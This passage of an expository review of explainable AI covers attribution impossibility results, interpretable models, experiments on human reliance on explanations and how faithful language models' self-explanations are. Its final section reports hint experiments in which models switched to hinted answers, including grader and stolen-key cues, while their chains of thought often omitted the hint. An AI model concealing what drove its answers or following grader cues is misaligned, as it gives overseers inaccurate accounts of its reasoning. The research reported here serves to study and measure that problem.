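The experiment concerns deliberate deception, which most banks have no reason to attempt. But even without deception, a bank's network may behave oddly on the artificial records, so LIME or SHAP could misdescribe how it treats actual customers.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a perfectly computed attribution may fail to answer an applicant's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which is why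 many people consider them more reliable.

A small example shows where the trouble comes from. Take two networks that use only the debt-to-income ratio. Both give our applicant, whose ratio is 45%, a score of 0.50, and both give an average score of 0.30 to the other people in the background sample, none of whom has a ratio near hers. Completeness then forces the attribution to be 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for both networks. But near the applicant they behave in opposite ways:

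| Debt-to-income ratio | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 45% (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If she paid off enough debt to reach 40%, her risk score would improve under the first network and get worse under the second. Nobody could tell from the attribution of 0.20 which network the bank was using. The same problem occurs in models with more features because, by linearity, the ratio's attribution stays at 0.20 when a model adds separate contributions from income or late payments.

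The theorem needs two assumptions. There must be room to vary the feature around the applicant's value, and some of the background sample must lie outside that range. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to do anything near the applicant and compensate further away, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Now suppose a loan officer uses only the attribution to choose between two hypotheses about the network, such as "the score rises with the ratio" and "the score falls". Let specificity be her chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity her chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the model on which she does worst. Then:

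specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The officer therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss, however she interprets the number.

An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret than a positive one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That does not follow in general, because a model's output can vary a great deal around a patient and still equal the average at that patient's exact values.

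The theorem does not contradict the attribution of 0.20, which correctly gives how far the applicant's score lies from the average. But it is a mistake to infer from that number what would happen if she changed her ratio, which is what an applicant usually wants to know. The theorem also does not cover several cases. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and for a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, even where SHAP may not.

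The guarantee has to hold for the worst possible model, but banks train ordinary ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined less extreme cases. They prove that, for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at finding which direction would raise the output and which features it was sensitive to. On simple tabular data, gradients and LIME could do better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, but the team tested individual pixels, so the result is weaker evidence about maps of larger regions.

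Their remedy is to query the model directly. To find out whether paying off debt would help our applicant, the bank can run its network on twenty versions of her record with debt ratios from 40% to 50%. This gives a definite answer for those twenty records. When features interact, the bank needs many more queries, since twenty values for each of four features make 160,000 combinations. The applicant also still depends on the bank to run them.

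### Should the bank give up its network?

Rudin would have the bank use an interpretable model instead. She disputes the common claim that such models are less accurate, noting that the chart DARPA used to illustrate the trade-off had no units on its axes and wasn't based on data. Her own evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and some false assumptions about it, which improved the predictions by more than 1%.

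Rudin also argues from human error. If clerks enter about 130 factors for COMPAS and have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With a scorecard that uses five facts, about 5% of forms would contain a mistake, and the person being judged could check all five facts.

These examples show that a developer should try an interpretable model first, but not that one will always be good enough, especially for images or translation. Rudin's most concrete proposal allows for this. For certain high-stakes decisions, the law would forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

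The proposal therefore doesn't require giving up accuracy, but it could be hard to enforce. A company can easily claim that no equally good interpretable model exists, and a regulator can refute this only by building one. The weaker version has a similar problem, because a company that wants to keep its opaque model has little reason to try hard to build a good interpretable one. A regulator could probably build one for credit data, where good scorecards are plentiful. Where nobody knows how to build an interpretable model, the rule would permit the opaque one and leave open how people should understand it.

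*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that several ways of finding explanations both simple and faithful are typically NP-hard or worse. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, and the time required can grow explosively with the size of the model. This supports Rudin's doubts about explanations. But she also points out that, for interpretable models, finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard in the worst case, yet her colleagues' software did it for the COMPAS data in under a minute. Similarly, the hardness proofs show that no method can be expected to work quickly for every network, but one may still work quickly for the bank's.

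How much accuracy to give up for a readable model also depends on why people want reasons. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, a review of an article by Babic and Cohen, Price (2025) argues that an interpretable model may be required when procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, and cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a law that takes this approach. Performance may matter more for other decisions, and he thinks these might include many medical ones. That seems right for a patient who mainly wants a correct diagnosis, but less so when a hospital uses a model to decide who gets a scarce treatment, because patients who are denied it have much the same claim to reasons as a refused borrower.

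### Are explanations useful idealisations?

Fleisher thinks critics of post-hoc explanation demand too much. By his account, they argue that an explanation such as LIME's probably gives no significant understanding of the model, because it computes a different function and sometimes disagrees with the model. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts both premises about LIME but denies that the conclusion follows, because the same reasoning would condemn much of science.

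The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules do not attract one another and take up almost no space. No such gas exists, but a student who learns the law understands gases better. Fleisher also gives the example of vampire bats, which share food with bats that have failed to feed. To explain how this sharing could have evolved, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. These assumptions are far from true, but they let biologists isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

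Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies can help in three ways. Its linear model is simple enough to follow. Weights of zero mark some features as unimportant. Using only small changes to the input keeps the explanation focused on patterns that a person could use. In one case he cites, LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The linear model worked very differently from the classifier, but it helped people find a real fault.

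The comparison shows that an explanation can simplify and still be useful, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular explanation is good. The analyst's income rule is simple, ignores postcode, and predicts 95% of the network's decisions, so it looks like a useful idealisation, yet postcode is the only feature that matters. Physicists can ignore the attraction between molecules because they know roughly when it is negligible, whereas the analyst does not know when postcode is.

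Fleisher's own account of understanding excludes the income rule. He requires an explanation to contain information about causal patterns, meaning how the output would change if one thing changed and the rest stayed fixed. The rule fails this requirement for every applicant. He also says that if a bank tells someone her income was too low, this "had better be true", because a false reason fails to respect any right she has to an explanation. An acceptable idealisation may therefore be wrong about how the network calculates, but it must be right about which features made the difference.

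He concedes that current methods may often fall short of this, citing the attacks by Slack and colleagues and the disagreement between methods. But he claims that nothing in principle prevents better ones. Much of Rudin's practical case still stands, because a bank has to choose from the methods that exist now.

Hatherley and colleagues (2025) defend post-hoc explanations in medicine. Their defence is most convincing when a doctor or developer can check what the explanation suggests. For example, Zech and colleagues found that a network relied on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine and had no medical meaning. Even Rudin allows that an explanation method would have exposed this fault. A hospital can test such a suspicion by covering the word and running the network again, so a rough explanation is enough to start the investigation. A doctor who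 uses the same rough explanation as a reason to accept a diagnosis has no comparable way to catch the explanation's mistakes.

### A true account of the model and a false account of the world

Scientists often want to learn about the world from an explanation, as well as about the model. For example, a biologist who trains a network to predict a disease may hope to learn what causes the disease. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that she cannot learn this from a reliable model and a faithful explanation alone. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and it can be reliable and faithfully explained without working in the same way as the disease.

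DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the maps were faithful. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals.

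Testing at new hospitals exposed that fault, but it would not expose every fault of this kind. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A network that detects posture would then make the same predictions as one that detects disease for every available patient, so no accuracy test could distinguish them. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient who lies as healthy patients do. They would have to create one by editing an existing image or find a ward that positions everyone identically, and they would need to suspect posture already to do either.

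In this case a faithful explanation would still be valuable, because it would show that the network relied on posture, and a radiologist would know that posture is not a disease. Oh and Jin can accept this, because the radiologist's knowledge comes from outside the model and the explanation.

They also consider a model that is right about every possible input and uses no misleading feature. One program could use the laws of motion to calculate how long a ball takes to fall, while another looked up the answer in an enormous table. Both would always be right, and both could be explained faithfully, but only the first would reveal anything about why balls fall as they do. A scientist who had only the second program and its explanation would have equally good evidence that the program was reliable and the explanation faithful, so she could not tell from that evidence which kind of program she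 had.

A developer could respond by building known causes into the model, so that it has to work as the world does. Oh and Jin reply that the developer's causal knowledge then justifies the conclusion. They add that a model can have the right main steps and still carry out each one differently from how the world does.

The argument looks sound, but it rules out less than it might appear to. Oh and Jin acknowledge that scientists would not normally publish a claim about a mechanism based on an attribution alone. They allow explanations to suggest hypotheses, provided theory or experiments give some reason to take them seriously. This is compatible with Oh's earlier defence of post-hoc explanations in science, which required researchers to test what the explanations suggest.

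The refused applicant is asking how the bank's network judged her, so the gap between model and world does not weaken her complaint. That gap matters more to the bank. Suppose a faithful attribution shows that late payments raise risk scores, and the bank starts sending payment reminders to prevent defaults. If losing a job causes both late payments and defaults, the reminders might reduce late payments without affecting defaults. The bank could test this by sending reminders to a random half of its borrowers and comparing the two halves' default rates.

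## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a model?

A loan officer could receive a faithful explanation of every score and still not know which scores to follow. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both overreliance, which is following a model when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is overriding it when it is right. In principle, explanations could reduce both mistakes, because an officer should doubt a score based on bad reasons and accept one based on good reasons. Most of the experiments below found no such benefit, but one group of researchers found conditions in which explanations help.

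### The standard experiment

Researchers typically assign people at random to three groups. One group does a task alone, another also sees a model's prediction, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. Only the comparison between the last two groups measures what the explanation adds. Researchers who compare only the first and third groups may credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the prediction.

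Researchers also need to score the cases the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. Suppose a bank gives its officers 100 old applications with known outcomes and asks whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. The bank's network predicts 80 of them correctly. Officers who see only the network's prediction follow it in 85% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. For officers who also see an explanation, the figures are 95% and 75%. Because there are only two possible answers, an officer who overrides a wrong prediction is always correct.

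| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Network right, officer follows | 68 | 76 |
| Network right, officer overrides | 12 | 4 |
| Network wrong, officer overrides | 10 | 5 |
| Network wrong, officer follows | 10 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 81 |

Accuracy rises by three points, and the officers do slightly better than the network would alone. But they catch only 5 of its 20 errors, down from 10. The explanations have made them more willing to follow the network whether it is right or wrong, which raises their accuracy only if the network is right more than about 71% of the time. If it had been right on only 60 applications, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the officers' accuracy from 71% to 67%.

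With explanations, the officers also share more of the network's mistakes. The network made 15 of their 19 mistakes too, compared with 10 of 22 without explanations. If the network tends to misjudge people who have recently moved house, officers who see explanations protect those people less from its mistakes, despite making fewer mistakes overall.

Some studies cannot detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will look like an improvement.

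### When the model is no better than the person

In several earlier studies, people became more accurate when a model explained its predictions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight tasks from such studies and found that in all of them the model did better alone than the person and model did together. In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the model's help, while the model alone was 87% accurate. People could have gained even more by always following the model, so their improvement is little evidence that they got better at judging when to rely on it.

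Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. Everyone who saw a recommendation also saw the model's confidence in it, so the study tested whether explanations helped beyond showing confidence. For the reviews, some participants saw the words that LIME identified as influential. For the logic questions, some saw a short argument written by one of the researchers.

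On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation that highlighted words supporting the recommendation. People working with the model did better than either could alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations made no statistically significant difference on any of them.

The averages hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions. Explaining the model's recommendation made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, whereas a loan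 officer who refuses an applicant seldom finds out whether that was the right decision.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations in which a researcher had picked out the most convincing phrases. When the model's confidence was low, the participant saw evidence for both answers. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but their answers were not significantly more accurate.

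### Readable models and strange apartments

These results might be due to LIME, which only approximates the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing some participants the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same prediction. Differences in behaviour therefore came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

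In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, so they understood it by Doshi-Velez and Kim's test. Yet on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box followed theirs. Everyone would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted their model's predictions.

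The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not. The result held when 750 new participants saw prices closer to the US average.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again led people to correct the model less when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one. Where seeing the weights did make people worse at catching mistakes, the test statistics imply a modest effect of roughly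 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload, meaning that people busy with the weights failed to notice the odd apartment. The warning's success supports the view that they missed it. But participants in the fourth experiment saw only a two-feature model, which is not much information, so "distraction" may be a better word than "overload".

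These results complicate the case for interpretable models but do not refute it. Although readable weights did not help people who were pricing one apartment after another, they did help the researchers, who found the strange apartments by reading the weights and asking where the model would go wrong. A bank's auditor could look for failures in a scorecard the same way.

### Clinicians and biased models

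In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Each judged two cases without a model, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw explanations of the models' predictions.

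One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were saliency maps, shown as heatmaps over the X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Someone who knew how to read the heatmaps could therefore have seen the fault.

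| | Accuracy compared with 73.0% alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heatmaps may have helped a little, but they did not undo most of the harm from the biased models. The heatmaps also showed no sign of increasing overreliance, unlike the explanations for the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study.

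A clinician benefits from such a heatmap only if she notices that the bright area is outside the lungs and then concludes that the prediction is unreliable. The heatmap does not show what the model inferred from the bones, so she may assume that the model detected something she missed. Jabbour said that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

A systematic review of explanations for medical images, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons. They read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but the further rise to 88.5% with the map was not significant. The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 people each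 saw one of three kinds of explanation, and those who saw counterfactuals reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw LIME or another attribution method. The participants were not clinicians, and their higher trust does not show that they trusted the right predictions.

### Do data scientists read explanations better?

The clinicians did not necessarily know machine learning, but the 11 participants in *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) were data scientists. The researchers gave them a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, together with the data and a tool for explaining the model. Six used an interpretable model with charts of each feature's effect, and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to them.

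In one case, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a spike in the predictions at age 38, but only 4 of the 11 participants identified the problem. Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that three job categories were really the same. The participants did better on broader questions. For example, ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today.

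Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, respondents tended to favour deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had replaced its explanations with nonsense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

Everyone in the observational study used a tool, so it does not show that the tools made anyone worse. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a control group that used an ordinary workflow. They asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. People given explanatory charts took about a fifth as long as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the team had expected to encourage more careful thought, also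 led to inaccurate answers and took more mental effort.

The team attributes this to *satisficing*, or stopping at an answer that seems good enough. Suppose an analyst wants to know what would have changed a model's prediction that a passenger survived the Titanic. A chart shows that older passengers were less likely to survive, so she answers "if he had been 70 instead of 37". That is plausible, but the model would still have predicted survival because he was travelling first class. Without the chart, she might have changed his age and run the model, which would have given her the right answer.

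The evidence on expertise is mixed. Experience made data scientists more cautious in the 2020 survey, but exploratory analyses of the 2024 experiment suggest that it did not stop them satisficing. In that experiment, accurate answers were associated with lower confidence and more scepticism. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. They found that novices used interpretability out of curiosity, while experts used it for efficiency and out of caution. Caution should help people catch mistakes, but a focus on efficiency could lead experts to miss them if they stop at the first plausible chart. The study did not test whether the experts relied on models more appropriately.

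### Explanations that make checking cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is often a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of catching a mistake. Explanations fail to reduce overreliance when checking an answer with them takes about as much work as finding the answer without help.

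They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, but not measurably in small or medium ones. Following a highlighted path through a large maze is much quicker than solving it alone. Exploratory results suggest that the paths also made people more accurate overall in the large mazes.

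The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right, up..."), which contained much the same information but were harder to check. People who read the directions relied on wrong answers more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation.

The researchers then made mistakes more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, each seeing about three wrong suggestions, this is weak evidence that overreliance can disappear entirely.

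In the fourth study, 114 people received a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved. They relied on wrong suggestions less when the bonus was larger, and highlighted paths again reduced overreliance. In the fifth study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

A simple calculation shows how these incentives work. Checking is worth the effort if

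p × q × v > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that a check will reveal the mistake, v is the value of avoiding it and c is the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always works, checking is worth 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus but only a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. If the AI is wrong one time in fifty, even the larger bonus makes checking worth only one cent. People therefore have less reason to check as models improve, although each remaining error may do as much harm as before.

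The loan officer could have less incentive to check than the participants did, because checking takes her effort while most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant. A clearer chart would lower c, but the bank might also have to raise v, for example by reviewing a sample of refusals and rewarding officers who catch errors.

### Signs of competence

Another proposed mechanism is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, whatever the explanation contains. This could account for both the data scientists who favoured deploying models with nonsensical explanations and the higher agreement with wrong recommendations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which people agreed with others' explanations even when the explanations were wrong.

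Martens, Shmueli and colleagues argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) that such explanations add to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. A doctor might follow flawed advice because the explanation fits what she already believes, and then think she understands the model. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the Titanic example, where people could settle for a plausible answer.

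The two mechanisms imply different results for the written directions. If any explanation makes an AI look competent, the directions should have increased overreliance above the level with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such increase, which counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation is always persuasive. However, a list of turns may look less impressive than a well-written argument.

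The content of the explanations could also explain why the maze and logic results differed. In the mazes, a wrong answer always came with a visible fault. In the logic test, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, in the same style. Participants could reject a path through a wall at a glance, but to reject a reasonable-sounding argument they had to do much of the reasoning the question required. Among the participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed, only 17 said they used explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used them to read faster.

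### When explanations help

Explanations are most likely to improve reliance when a person can use them to check the answer against something other than the model. In the experiments, people could check it against the walls of the maze. If the loan officer reads in an explanation that four late payments counted against an applicant, she can open the file and may discover that two of them belong to another customer with the same name. An attribution of 0.22 for late payments is much harder to check, because nothing in the file shows how much late payments should count. Explanations can therefore help her catch errors in the record without helping her catch errors in what the network learned.

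Explanations also help more when the task would be hard without them. An officer who can judge a simple application in a minute gains little from a chart that takes a minute to read. But when an application includes several hundred pages of accounts, an explanation that identifies the three transactions behind the score could make a check practical.

The order in which people see information probably matters too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding its internals until someone asks for them. They also recommend warning people about unusual cases, which worked in their fourth experiment. A bank could train a second model to flag applicants unlike its past borrowers. These suggestions still need testing in real workplaces, where a loan officer who handles fifty applications a day might enter a careless first estimate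 to save time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research that used "cognitive forcing functions" to make people think, such as having them wait before they could see an explanation. This reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct predictions less often. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chose software by user satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective designs.

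In the bank's test of 100 applications, officers using a better design would still follow 95% of the correct predictions but catch 10 of the 20 errors instead of 5, so they would make 86 correct decisions. To test whether a new explanation achieves this, the bank needs enough cases where the network is wrong. If each officer saw only three such cases, one lucky guess would raise her measured error detection rate by 33 percentage points, so the bank would need many officers or many more errors to trust the result.

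## How far can explanations of large language models be trusted?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so unlike the bank's neural network, it can write an explanation of its own output. Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's whole file and asks whether to lend to her. The model recommends refusing, and when the loan officer asks why, it replies that her four late payments suggest she is struggling with her debts. The officer didn't need attribution software to get this reply, and it is easier to read than a list of numbers.

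A reason written after the answer, like this one, cannot have caused the answer. Many current models also write out working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model processes its own earlier words, but the answer may also depend on things the text leaves out. Researchers can instead analyse the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the file. The activations are part of the computation that produced the answer, but interpreting them requires a further method, which can be wrong.

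### Reasons given after the answer

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons models give for their answers are not really explanations. When the officer asks for a reason, the model runs again and produces text that suits her question. If this second run has no access to the parameters and activations behind the recommendation, its text cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He thinks asking for the answer and the reason in one prompt does not solve the problem, although it may improve the answer.

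Sarkar gives the example of a New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real. It replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases, but the case did not exist. The lawyer had relied on one ChatGPT output to verify another. Sarkar still thinks exoplanations, the explanations a model generates for its own output, can usefully prompt people to consider arguments for and against an answer, as long as the software does not present them as accounts of how the model works.

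Sarkar's argument depends on its stated condition being true. In most language models, the activations from earlier text remain available while the model writes later text, so a model could in principle use them when someone asks it for a reason. Researchers call this *privileged access*, meaning that the model has information about itself that an outsider who saw the same inputs and outputs would lack.

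Some apparent cases of privileged access have a simpler explanation. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its wording is. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes later work by Song and colleagues in which a different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites evidence for privileged access from Binder and colleagues, who found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour.

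Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model has privileged access to its internal states by planting one and asking about it. He recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text, which left a pattern representing capitals. He then added this pattern to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could have inferred this.

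In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added a "bread" pattern to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that its reply depended on its earlier activations as well as on the visible text, which we would not expect from Sarkar's argument.

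However, Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. He calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent the other details they give about the experience. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a much weaker effect in an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. Planting a concept raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, although better prompts made the effect much larger. Noticing one strong, artificial pattern is also much easier than listing the factors behind a loan refusal.

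Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a problem closer to the bank's. They trained models to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly generated preferences over five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training data contained only choices, not the preferences. The team compared the weights implied by a model's choices with the weights it gave when asked.

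A 32-billion-parameter model learned to make good decisions before it learned to describe them accurately. Part-way through training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the weights it said it used had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it actually used. After further training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family chose about as well but never learned to describe their decisions accurately. If a bank trained a language model on its past lending decisions, good recommendations would therefore be little evidence that the model's stated reasons were accurate.

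The team also looked for an internal sign of accurate reports by comparing which parts of the trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. Such a sign could eventually help people judge a report they cannot check. But all 32 models with accurate reports started from one partly trained model and all 32 with inaccurate reports from another, so the starting points may partly explain the difference.

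A self-explanation can also be useful without privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked other models to predict a model's answers to related questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but even for the best models, they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. The loan officer could benefit in the same way if the model's stated reasons helped her predict its next recommendation. However, a model might explain itself fairly well just by guessing how a system like it would decide.

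In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Sarkar was therefore probably wrong that models can never report on their own processing, but his practical advice still holds, because an officer who reads a single self-explanation cannot tell whether it is accurate.

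### The hint experiment

Researchers often test a chain of thought by planting a hint. For *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), they took 100 stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing stories whose authors the community had clearly judged to be in the wrong. The experiment works as follows:

1. Ask the model whether the author was in the wrong, and record its answer.
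2. Ask again with one extra sentence: an expert thinks the author was *not* in the wrong.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to the expert's.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the expert.

If the hint changed 200 answers and the chain of thought mentioned it in 50 of them, the model's score would be 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the position of the correct answers, could change models' answers. The models' reasoning generally left out the cue and gave other justifications. Those models predated today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering.

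Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 openly available models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The models mentioned the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% and varying little with model size.

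It would be a mistake to conclude that models had become more honest since the Anthropic study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, the judging was different and the developer may have updated the model. He also had the same chains of thought judged in two ways, with quite different results:

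| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

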